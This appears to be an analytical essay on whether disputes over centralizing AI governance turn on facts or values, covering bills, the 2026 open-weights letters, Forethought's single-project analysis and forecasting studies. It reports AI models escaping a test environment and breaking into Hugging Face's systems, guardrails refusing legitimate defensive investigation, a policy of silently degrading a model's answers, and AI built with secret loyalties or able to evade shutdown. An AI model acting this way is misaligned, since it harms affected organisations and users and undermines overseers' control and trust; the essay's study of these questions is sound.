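# Facts and values in the dispute over centralizing AI governance

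## What the two sides claim about centralizing AI

Centralizing AI governance means letting one or a few bodies decide how the most capable AI is built, tested or released. These could be a regulator, a national laboratory, an international organisation or a handful of companies that keep their best models to themselves. Centralizers, who want more concentrated control, mostly fear that advanced AI will help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or that its makers will lose control of it. They think a few gatekeepers can prevent this better than many independent actors can. Decentralizers, who want to spread control widely, reply that gatekeepers make mistakes, serve themselves and shut out rivals, and that many independent developers and users will catch problems that a few insiders miss.

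The two camps disagree partly about facts, including whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how quickly a capability spreads from the company that first reaches it, and how well public institutions handle this sort of governance. They also disagree about values, such as how much liberty to trade for safety and how large a risk to accept. Evidence can narrow the factual disagreements, but it does little to resolve a dispute between people who already agree on the facts.

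### Four forms of centralization

The most thorough form of centralization is a single state-backed project, in which a government runs the development of the most advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development. The paper, which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, warns that an incautious or insecure project could damage national security more than the status quo.

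Licensing or mandatory testing leaves development with private companies but gives an outside body a say before a model reaches the public. As of November 2026, the US federal framework for such review is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The National Security Agency would get 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine a covered model. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

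Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a milder draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could seek the block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Both bills require testing, but under Gottheimer's a release normally waits for the reviewer, while under Anthropic's it goes ahead unless a judge stops it.

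A third form restricts access to a model's weights or to its dangerous functions. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training, and lets customers send queries. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Companies often restrict access for their own reasons, but governments can also push them to do so. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged it similarly capable.

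An international authority would do some of these things across borders. Proposals for one are less developed, and most concern the steps that would come before it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the United States might begin with domestic regulation and then try to expand it into international coordination.

Someone can favour one of these forms without favouring the others. In July 2026, OpenAI signed a letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models. In September, it asked Congress for compulsory testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluations that models must pass before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These positions are consistent, because a company can think that anyone should be free to publish a model that has passed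 the test. A decentralizer who mainly distrusts large AI companies might welcome a government tester as a check on them, while one who mainly distrusts the state would not.

### Five kinds of premise and a test

To sort the claims that people make about all this, it helps to have a fixed set of boxes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, devised one for a study of podcast interviews about AI risk, where they found opponents on existential risk parting mainly over causes and forecasts. They treat an opinion as the end of a chain of premises, each of one of five types:

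- A factual premise asserts that something is or was the case ("several companies publish their weights").
- A forecast asserts that something will happen ("AI will soon do most AI research").
- A causal premise asserts that one thing produces, prevents or changes another ("publishing weights helps defenders").
- A definitional premise fixes what a term covers ("a model counts as dangerous if it can design a pathogen").
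- An evaluative premise judges something good, bad, desirable or undesirable ("no company should hold this much power").

An observer can choose a kind of remedy based on the type of premise in dispute. People can update forecasts as evidence accumulates, and research and critical tests can narrow causal disputes. For definitions and evaluations, Koçak and colleagues recommend translation, reframing or negotiation. They also allow for unstated premises that a speaker's conclusion depends on. Speakers leave out evaluations more often than other premises, which makes it easy to mistake a value for a fact.

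The distinction between evaluative disagreement and the other types is much older than AI. The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) separated disagreement in belief, which concerns what the facts are, from disagreement in attitude, which concerns what to favour or oppose. He thought that moral problems almost always involve both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. One of his examples is a union and a company arguing over wages. They may disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company can afford. They also disagree in attitude, because the union wants higher wages and the company opposes them. If the two come to agree on all the facts but keep their different aims, Stevenson wrote in 1944, "they will still have an ethical issue that is unresolved". Once they agree in attitude, the issue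 is settled, even if some of the facts remain open to debate. Attitudes also determine which facts are relevant to a quarrel, according to Oxford University Press's summary of his essay "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement".

This provides a test for any dispute over centralizing AI. Suppose both sides agreed on all the facts, including what causes what and what will happen. Any remaining disagreement would be about values. A disagreement over definitions may or may not remain, since the two sides may just use a word differently, or one of them may have built a value judgment into its definition.

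Nobody can run the test in full, since nobody has all the answers. It works better on one claim at a time, by asking what a speaker would still object to if they turned out to be wrong about a particular fact. Someone who believes in moral truths can use the test just as well, because it doesn't depend on Stevenson's further view that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes.

### The July 2026 exchange over open weights

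In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The published text lists 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, according to *Open letters about AI development* by the software developer Willison (2026). Google and OpenAI signed after publication, leaving Anthropic as the only leading AI lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

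The table sorts the main claims from each text. Some of the placements are debatable, and a few claims would fit in two rows.

| Type | Nvidia and co-signers | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Developers lose control of weights once they release them; outsiders can breach closed models too. | Nobody can withdraw released weights; Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. |
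| Forecast | AI use will grow to billions of everyday tasks. | Biology will probably favour attackers strongly (a worry, he says, and not a finding). |
| Causal | Open weights create rivalry and lower costs; they broaden defensive capability; premature restrictions drive innovation overseas. | A ban on use by US businesses would not stop bad actors; without US chips, China cannot build more powerful models than the US. |
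| Definitional | Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) differs from misappropriation; AI leadership means a strong open ecosystem, not one leading model. | Mandatory tests apply to "sufficiently capable" models, a class whose boundary someone has to draw. |
| Evaluative | Many people, not a few, should share the gains from AI; prohibiting open weights is the wrong response to their risks. | Open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good; authoritarian supremacy in AI is a graver worry than misuse. |

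Both sides accept that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Both want targeted legal measures against abusive distillation, although Amodei has far more of it in mind. Both also reject a ban on open-weight models, Amodei because it would not reach the people he worries about. They agree in attitude on that one policy, and by Stevenson's reasoning this settles the issue, even though they still dispute some of the related facts.

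Their sharpest factual disagreement is over whether broad access to advanced AI helps defence. Nvidia and its co-signers argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that open models broaden this capability. Amodei denies that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers" and thinks it at least as likely to help attackers more. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone weaponize a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years at best. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence of how long defence takes.

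These are opposed causal claims, but they collide less squarely than they seem to. The signatories are talking about cybersecurity and Amodei's example is a virus, so both could be right, each in his own field. "Necessarily" is also Amodei's word. The signatories claim that defenders need access, which is compatible with attackers gaining even more from it. The trouble is that their conclusion then needs something extra. In the notation of Koçak and colleagues, where + joins premises that work together and ⇒ marks what follows from them, the argument runs roughly:

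(attackers use advanced AI + defenders need comparable models + open weights supply them + *restriction would not disarm the attackers*) ⇒ do not prohibit open weights

The premise in italics is not in the letter. The signatories could instead claim that defenders gain more on balance, but their argument needs one of these two claims, and evidence could support or undermine either.

An incident from the same month gives them some support. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff first used Anthropic's closed models to investigate, but the guardrails blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish reverse-engineering an attack from launching one. A Chinese open-weight model then proved useful, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).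 This single case cannot show who gains on balance, and a closed provider could probably meet the same need by unlocking its model for vetted defenders.

Amodei responds to the uncertainty by proposing to test models before release and base decisions on the results. Testing suits a causal claim, but pre-release tests mostly measure what a model could do in an attacker's hands. It is harder to tell how much defenders would gain from the weights before they have them. The signatories also want evidence, asking for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but they do not say whether a harm that appears only in a test would count as demonstrated. If it would not, the two sides differ over when to act under uncertainty. That is partly a question of how much risk to accept, which tests can't settle. Mandatory testing is also a form of centralization, so a decentralizer who distrusts the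 tester has to accept some centralization before seeing the evidence.

The signatories' other main worry is harder to classify. They argue that if only a few closed models offer advanced AI, one breach or breakdown can do wide damage, competition suffers, and critical technology ends up "in the hands of a few providers". The claims about breakdowns and competition are causal, but the signatories don't state what harm they mean by the last phrase. Perhaps it is shorthand for outages, lock-in and high prices. That would also be a causal claim, and a record of secure, cheap and reliable service from a few closed providers should ease their worry. Or they may think it wrong for a few companies to hold such a technology, however well they run it. In a coalition of 235 companies, some probably mean the first, some the second, and some both.

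Other writers make the causal and evaluative claims separately. Brookings warns that dominance by a few closed providers would bring an "overconcentration of power", and it names regulatory capture (an industry bending its regulators to its own interests) and policies that keep new firms out as concerns. That is mostly a causal claim that evidence could test, although "over-" implies a value judgment. The Databricks co-founder Konwinski makes the evaluative claim in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He discusses an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski's objection, that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make", would stand even if everyone agreed that the policy had been wise. It is close to what philosophers call the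 demand for non-domination, freedom from another's unchecked power even when that power is benign. Konwinski also makes a causal argument that broad participation catches errors that secretive labs would miss. Evidence could count against that argument without affecting his complaint about authority.

### The request for tools to slow the frontier

On 28 July, a day after Anthropic's reply, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI that does AI research. The statement had 1,134 signatures when The Next Web published *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison. The signatories wanted the ability to slow development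 but did not yet ask anyone to do so (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan find three implicit claims in the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building an option to slow down is a good way to address them. The first is a forecast and the second is a causal claim. The third combines a causal belief, that such tools would work, with a judgment that the time gained is worth delaying cures and other benefits. Many of the signatories work for companies that had just backed open weights. They can support both open weights and pacing, because openness concerns who may have a model and pacing concerns how soon anyone builds the next one. The two could still conflict in practice, since a body that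 can slow every leading developer would need a great deal of power over them. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had moved from wanting the option to slow down to wanting to use it.

### One Western AGI project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, is the most careful public attempt to weigh the single-project form of centralization. The paper, a self-described rough research note, compares one Western project with several on racing, power concentration and information security.

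A merger would end competition between Western developers and so reduce the pressure to neglect safety. The authors expect the gain to be modest. Teams inside one project can still race each other, regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them, and competition sometimes pushes companies to look safer than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is even less clear. Pooling computing power might speed up the American effort, and a longer lead would leave more time to slow down at the dangerous stage. But China might centralize too, and bureaucracy might slow an American project. If politicians had promoted the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it harder to pause.

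Centralizing AI development would clearly make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control, for instance by building AI systems with secret loyalties to them, though how much easier is uncertain. With one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Competition would no longer push the developer to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The project and the government would also grow closer together. Designers could add checks and balances, but these would depend on policy alone, whereas separate companies have to compete to survive. Forethought asks what would stop a hugely powerful project from ignoring the checks.

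Merging AI projects into one could help or harm information security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more resources to defend them, but it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew very large, it could have more people and buildings to protect than several small projects. Some researchers conclude that a merger would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

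They find it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be net bad because of the risk from concentrated power. They say they could change their minds if they saw proof that only a merged project could secure its weights, evidence that regulation cannot restrain racing between companies, a Chinese response weaker than they expect, or a convincing design for a project that could not abuse its position. All four are factual cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's conclusion. Two years later, federal testing is still voluntary, which weakens their optimism about regulation, but testing may become compulsory. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for compulsory rules, though it thinks divided government makes their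 scope and timing uncertain.

They also describe mixed designs. A single project might do only the initial large-scale training and the safety testing, then share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Or several projects might continue, with a central body approving any significantly more capable system. Someone who supported the second design would favor centralized licensing but not a single state project.

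One of their cruxes is how much weight to give the risk of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). They put the chance that it causes a catastrophe below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates, and they admit that they have not modelled how this risk trades off against tyranny. A reader who accepted their whole causal picture but thought the chance far higher could reasonably favour a merger, and that disagreement would be empirical. The authors also ask readers whether they would prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to reach AGI before China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. Two people could agree on the probability of every outcome and still choose differently.

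## What text analysis and forecasting studies find the disagreement to be about

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the dispute over centralizing AI is about facts and how much is about values. Researchers have measured something similar for AI risk in general, either by analyzing interviews or by having opponents debate for weeks and record their probabilities. In both cases, people disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. This finding applies only partly to centralization, and a survey of economists gives reason to doubt that the content of an argument shows what causes it.

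### Dissecting podcast interviews

Koçak and colleagues applied their five premise types to episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The long-form interview show has hosted many AI researchers and executives. Language models summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then split the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most supported by four to seven premises.

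The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic. They compared 9,182 pairs on existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or comes close to doing so. For each pair, the models judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, the models identified where the two arguments contradict each other and labelled each contradiction by premise type. They also judged whether each contradiction would disappear if the speakers settled one of the others. Koçak and colleagues call a contradiction that would remain a "root" divergence. This test is close to the one for value disagreement in the previous section, but it covers one premise at a time.

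One pair consists of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks that the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. The models found seven contradictions between them and traced these to three roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace (a forecast)
- whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, which would make failures recoverable (a causal claim)
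- whether the historical pattern of new technologies prompting countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance (a factual claim)

Both men treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun's claim that many competing AI systems would hold rogue ones in check is also a standard argument for decentralization, so at least one of these sources of disagreement bears directly on centralization.

The table gives each premise type's share of the root divergences in three debates. The figure in brackets is a baseline.

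| Premise type | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

The study needs a baseline because people state many facts, which would often appear among the contradictions even if they were no more contentious than other claims. For each pair of arguments, the researchers counted the premises of each type and assumed that contradictions would occur in the same proportions. If 8 of 20 premises were factual, they expected 40% of the contradictions to be factual. On existential risk, forecasts made up about a tenth of the premises but a quarter of the roots, while claims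 about present and past facts accounted for half as many roots as expected.

The existential risk debate has few evaluative roots partly because the models classified many value clashes as stemming from other disagreements. Evaluative contradictions were 16.1% of all contradictions there but only 11.1% of the roots. For example, someone might call a precaution unjustified only because they think the danger is remote, and would probably drop that judgment if their forecast changed.

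Evaluative roots are nearly three times as common in the debate over AI companions as in the existential risk debate. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute her measurements but questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is the same good as human company, which better measurements of loneliness would not settle. But the companionship debate is small, with 36 optimistic conclusions and 29 pessimistic ones, and its evaluative share is not reliably above its own baseline (the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8.8 points below to 17.2 points above).

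### How far to trust the sorting

Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models extracted. They first extracted arguments themselves from 30 of the summaries, then reviewed the models' extractions from the same texts. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. The researchers repeated the exercise with output from June 2026, and both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found no fabrications. This is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into premises, but the second check reused the same 30 summaries, and people tend to accept a plausible answer when they are shown one.

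The students did not check the later steps, on which the percentages in the table depend. The only check on those steps is whether the models agree with each other. DeepSeek and Claude worked independently, and a third model, GPT-4.1, made the final decision. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict 74% of the time and placed it at exactly the same point 60% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time. Errors on this scale could shift the shares by several points, but would probably not turn an 11% share into the largest one. A bias common to all three models would not show up in these agreement rates.

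Unstated values are a bigger worry. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises implicit, against 9% of their factual ones, so the models had to infer what each speaker must have assumed for the argument to make sense. A model will probably supply something uncontroversial, such as "human extinction is bad". If the speaker actually held a more contentious view, such as that avoiding extinction justifies almost any restriction on liberty, the method could easily miss it. Koçak and colleagues reply that they recovered implicit values instead of discarding them, and that these values do show up as contradictions in the companionship debate. This answers the charge that they ignored values, but it doesn't show that the values they recovered are the ones the speakers held.

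The speakers were also an unusual group, chosen by Fridman, and the authors acknowledge that his show leans towards scientific and technological arguments. Guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. Legislators and officials, who would have to write the rules for a centralized regime, might argue quite differently.

The optimistic and pessimistic camps also do not match the two sides of the centralization dispute. In the catalogue of arguments about existential risk, seven pessimists share the decentralizers' fear that concentrated AI power would enable authoritarian control. Another pessimist makes a centralizer's argument, that releasing advanced models openly before anyone can align them could be catastrophic. One optimist expects open source and competition to stop any single player from dominating the technology. Two pessimists could therefore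 disagree completely about licensing, but the study would not have compared their views on existential risk because it only paired pessimists with optimists.

Applying the same method to centralization would probably yield an evaluative share above 11%. Nearly everyone in the existential risk debate agrees that extinction would be terrible, but there is no similar consensus about how bad it would be for one competent agency or company to control advanced AI.

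### Eight weeks of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records of prediction) forecast threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants had four months and incentives to persuade each other, but neither group changed its estimates much. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged seriously with the other side.

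The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly AI safety researchers. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held moderated one-to-one calls in which each had to summarize the other's view.

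The two groups barely converged. The skeptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of them lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed this to the growing attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

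Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarize most of the other's best arguments. One notable exception was the concerned participants' argument that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left this out.

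The groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed greatly over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

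Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent evidence that causal models and forecasts, rather than moral conflict, drive disputes about AI risk. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the organizers asked for the probability of a precisely defined event, and a person's values shouldn't affect the answer. Participants could have disagreed fiercely about how much liberty to give up for safety without it affecting their forecasts.

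Some skeptics also thought their own low estimates were high enough to worry about. One said 1% was a high risk, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. So people can disagree widely about the facts and still hold similar views on policy.

### Scoring a crux

The participants and organizers generated about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them about whether an event would happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored the best of these on two measures, both averages over the possible answers to a question. Value of information is how much learning the answer would change one person's belief. Value of discrimination is how much it would change the gap between two people's beliefs.

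Call the big question U and the possible crux C. The standard formula for value of information (VOI) is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Here P(U | C) is the probability of U if C happens, and D measures how far a belief has moved from p to q:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory, and it fits the examples in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A concerned participant starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the probability rises to 29.7%. The value of learning whether the event happens is 0.029, about 5% of the 0.562 they would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. The matching skeptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, for a value of information about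 10% of their maximum. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was roughly this informative.

For two people, A and B, value of discrimination (VOD) can be written as the current gap minus the expected gap:

VOD = |A − B| − [w × |A's belief if C − B's belief if C| + (1 − w) × |A's belief if not C − B's belief if not C|]

The weight w is the probability of C. The two people may give C different probabilities, so the example below uses the average.

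Suppose Ana, a centralizer, and Ben, a decentralizer, are arguing about whether governments should license open-weight models. U is the event that an attack using an open-weight model kills at least 10,000 people by 2040, if governments leave releases unrestricted. C is the event that a well-run trial finds by 2030 that an open-weight model greatly helps untrained people with the laboratory steps for making a dangerous virus.

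| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the trial finds this | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of the attack if it does | 30% | 12% |
| Chance of the attack if it doesn't | 5% | 2% |
| Chance of the attack overall | 20% | 4% |

Ana's value of information is 0.6 × 0.028 + 0.4 × 0.094, or about 0.054, which is 11% of her maximum. Ben's is 0.2 × 0.055 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.016, which is 10% of his. Relative to the most each could learn, the trial is about as informative to them as the better cruxes in the study were to its participants.

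Ana's and Ben's estimates are 16 points apart now. If the trial finds substantial help, the gap will grow to 18 points, because Ana's estimate will rise more than Ben's. If it doesn't, the gap will shrink to 3 points. With w at 40%, the expected gap is 0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 3 = 9 points. The value of discrimination is therefore 16 − 9 = 7 points, so we would expect the trial to close 44% of the gap.

The study's real cruxes did far worse. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.48.

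The trial narrows the gap between Ana and Ben so much because they expect different results from it. If both gave it a 40% chance of finding substantial help and kept their other conditional beliefs, Ana's overall probability would be 15% and Ben's 6%, a gap of 9 points. Each would learn something from the trial, but the expected gap afterward would still be 9 points. In general, if two people with consistent probabilities agree on how likely each result is, learning the result cannot be expected to narrow the gap between them. Centralizers and decentralizers who want a useful experiment should therefore choose one for which they expect different results.

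### What has happened to the questions since

Most of the study's questions won't resolve until 2030. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the kind of real-world demonstration that the skeptics said would persuade them more than theory. It doesn't clearly satisfy the METR question, since breaking into another company's systems is different from copying oneself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown. But a skeptic who had ruled out such behaviour by 2026 should probably revise their view.

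In the earlier tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is some evidence in the experts' favour, but a better forecast about mathematics doesn't show that their forecasts about extinction are better too. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much accurate forecasts for 2030 should increase trust in a group's forecasts for 2100.

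Some of the reasons for updating also look weaker now. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 21% to 18%, partly because they thought at least the EU and the US were fairly likely to adopt regulation that meaningfully reduced the risk. The EU has passed its AI Act, but federal testing in the US is still voluntary.

### Why evidence can fail to settle a factual dispute

People can still disagree after 80 hours of discussion without having different values, because they can have different priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing a piece of evidence.

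Suppose a skeptic and a concerned participant start at the study's final medians, 0.12% and 20%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If both reason perfectly, the skeptic rises to about 1.2% and the concerned participant to about 71%, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 70. The evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in the world heading for catastrophe to bring the skeptic up to 20%. The two could disagree this much even if they cared equally about human survival.

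A well-known theorem by Robert Aumann seems to rule this out. He proved that two rational people with the same priors must assign the same probability to an event if each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. But real people don't start from identical priors, and partly for this reason *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* treats the theorem as a doubtful guide to practical disagreements. In policy debates, people rarely even state their priors. Ezra Karger, who worked on both forecasting projects, made this point in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that congressional hearings on AI tend to assume the risks are big enough to matter without anyone giving a number.

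People also differ in how far they trust long arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues found the concerned group more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted real-world examples. Differences at each step compound. Suppose that catastrophe requires five things to go wrong. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, given the ones before, gets 33% overall. Someone who gives each 30% gets 0.24%, more than a hundred times lower, even though their estimates for each step differ by less than a factor of three. The result also depends on which outcome is thought to require many steps. Skeptics thought that extinction did, while a concerned participant said that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival has many requirements.

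Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued over whether this is a real difference in worldview. One suggested that it might be special pleading unless the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. Another thought that anyone predicting a break with history has to offer a theory, because history has no examples to offer. A third accepted this but replied that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them. This dispute over standards of evidence doesn't fit neatly into the five premise types, and Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for it. Their models classified disagreements about whether an estimate was good enough to act on as evaluative.

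Opponents also commonly fail to converge in disputes that are clearly not moral. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scholars whether working with an opponent had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none and about 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group said the work had shown when each side's theory held.

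Social ties also matter. In the AI study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. People can reasonably be swayed by their peers, since a trusted colleague may have noticed something they missed, but this can also become motivated reasoning.

Persistent disagreement is therefore fairly weak evidence that the two sides hold different values. A centralizer and a decentralizer who have heard the same evidence about misuse may still have different priors about how often dangerous technologies get out of control, or how often regulators fail. Centralizers are probably wrong to assume that their opponents don't care about mass casualties, and decentralizers are probably wrong to assume that theirs don't care about freedom.

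### Economists and their values

In his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", Milton Friedman claimed that disinterested citizens, at least in the West, disagreed about economic policy mostly because they made different predictions about its effects. His example was the minimum wage. He thought supporters and opponents both wanted everyone to earn a living wage but disagreed about whether a minimum wage would help. On this view, better economics would eventually produce agreement on policy.

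Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba tested a claim close to this one in a 1998 article in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. They surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American research universities. They asked for opinions on specific policy proposals, best estimates of relevant economic quantities with 95% confidence intervals, and views on questions of value, such as how to trade efficiency against equity. They also asked which political party each economist identified with. The economists' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates or their party. Their estimates varied widely, and their confidence intervals were too narrow given how much they disagreed.

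This counts against Friedman's view, since these were experts who had read the same literature, but it isn't conclusive. A single best estimate is a noisy measure of what someone believes about a policy's effects, and noise weakens its correlation with policy positions. Some of the values questions, such as those about redistributing income, come close to asking about policy directly, which would strengthen their correlation with policy positions. The survey also can't rule out that economists describe their values to suit the policies they already favor.

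Still, it exposes a limit of the podcast study. Economists' published arguments about tax or wages are full of causal claims, so a model sorting them by premise type would probably classify most of the profession's disagreement as causal, even though the economists' positions followed their values. Koçak and colleagues note that they analyse the reasoning people express, which may not be the reasoning that produced the opinion. Someone might defend open-weight models entirely with claims about cybersecurity and keep defending them even if all those claims proved false.

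The same kind of survey would work for centralization. Respondents would say whether they support compulsory licensing, restrictions on open weights or a single national project, and estimate the probabilities of a mass-casualty attack and of an entrenched abuse of power under each policy. They would also say how bad they think those outcomes are, and whether they would object to a single controller that never abused its position. Trials like Ana and Ben's could be expected to shift opinion if support for licensing varied with the probability estimates, but would probably change few minds if it varied with the answers about power.

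## Experiments on how political identity shapes beliefs about AI risk

Values may shape people's factual estimates as well as their policy positions. If so, two people could sincerely disagree about whether open-weight models help attackers because of loyalties that no experiment on attackers would change. Psychologists have looked for this effect in disputes over guns, climate change and Covid-19. They have often found that people read evidence more accurately when it suits their side, but they disagree about why. The best-known result, that people who are good with numbers are the most biased, has mostly failed to replicate.

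### How a factual claim becomes a badge
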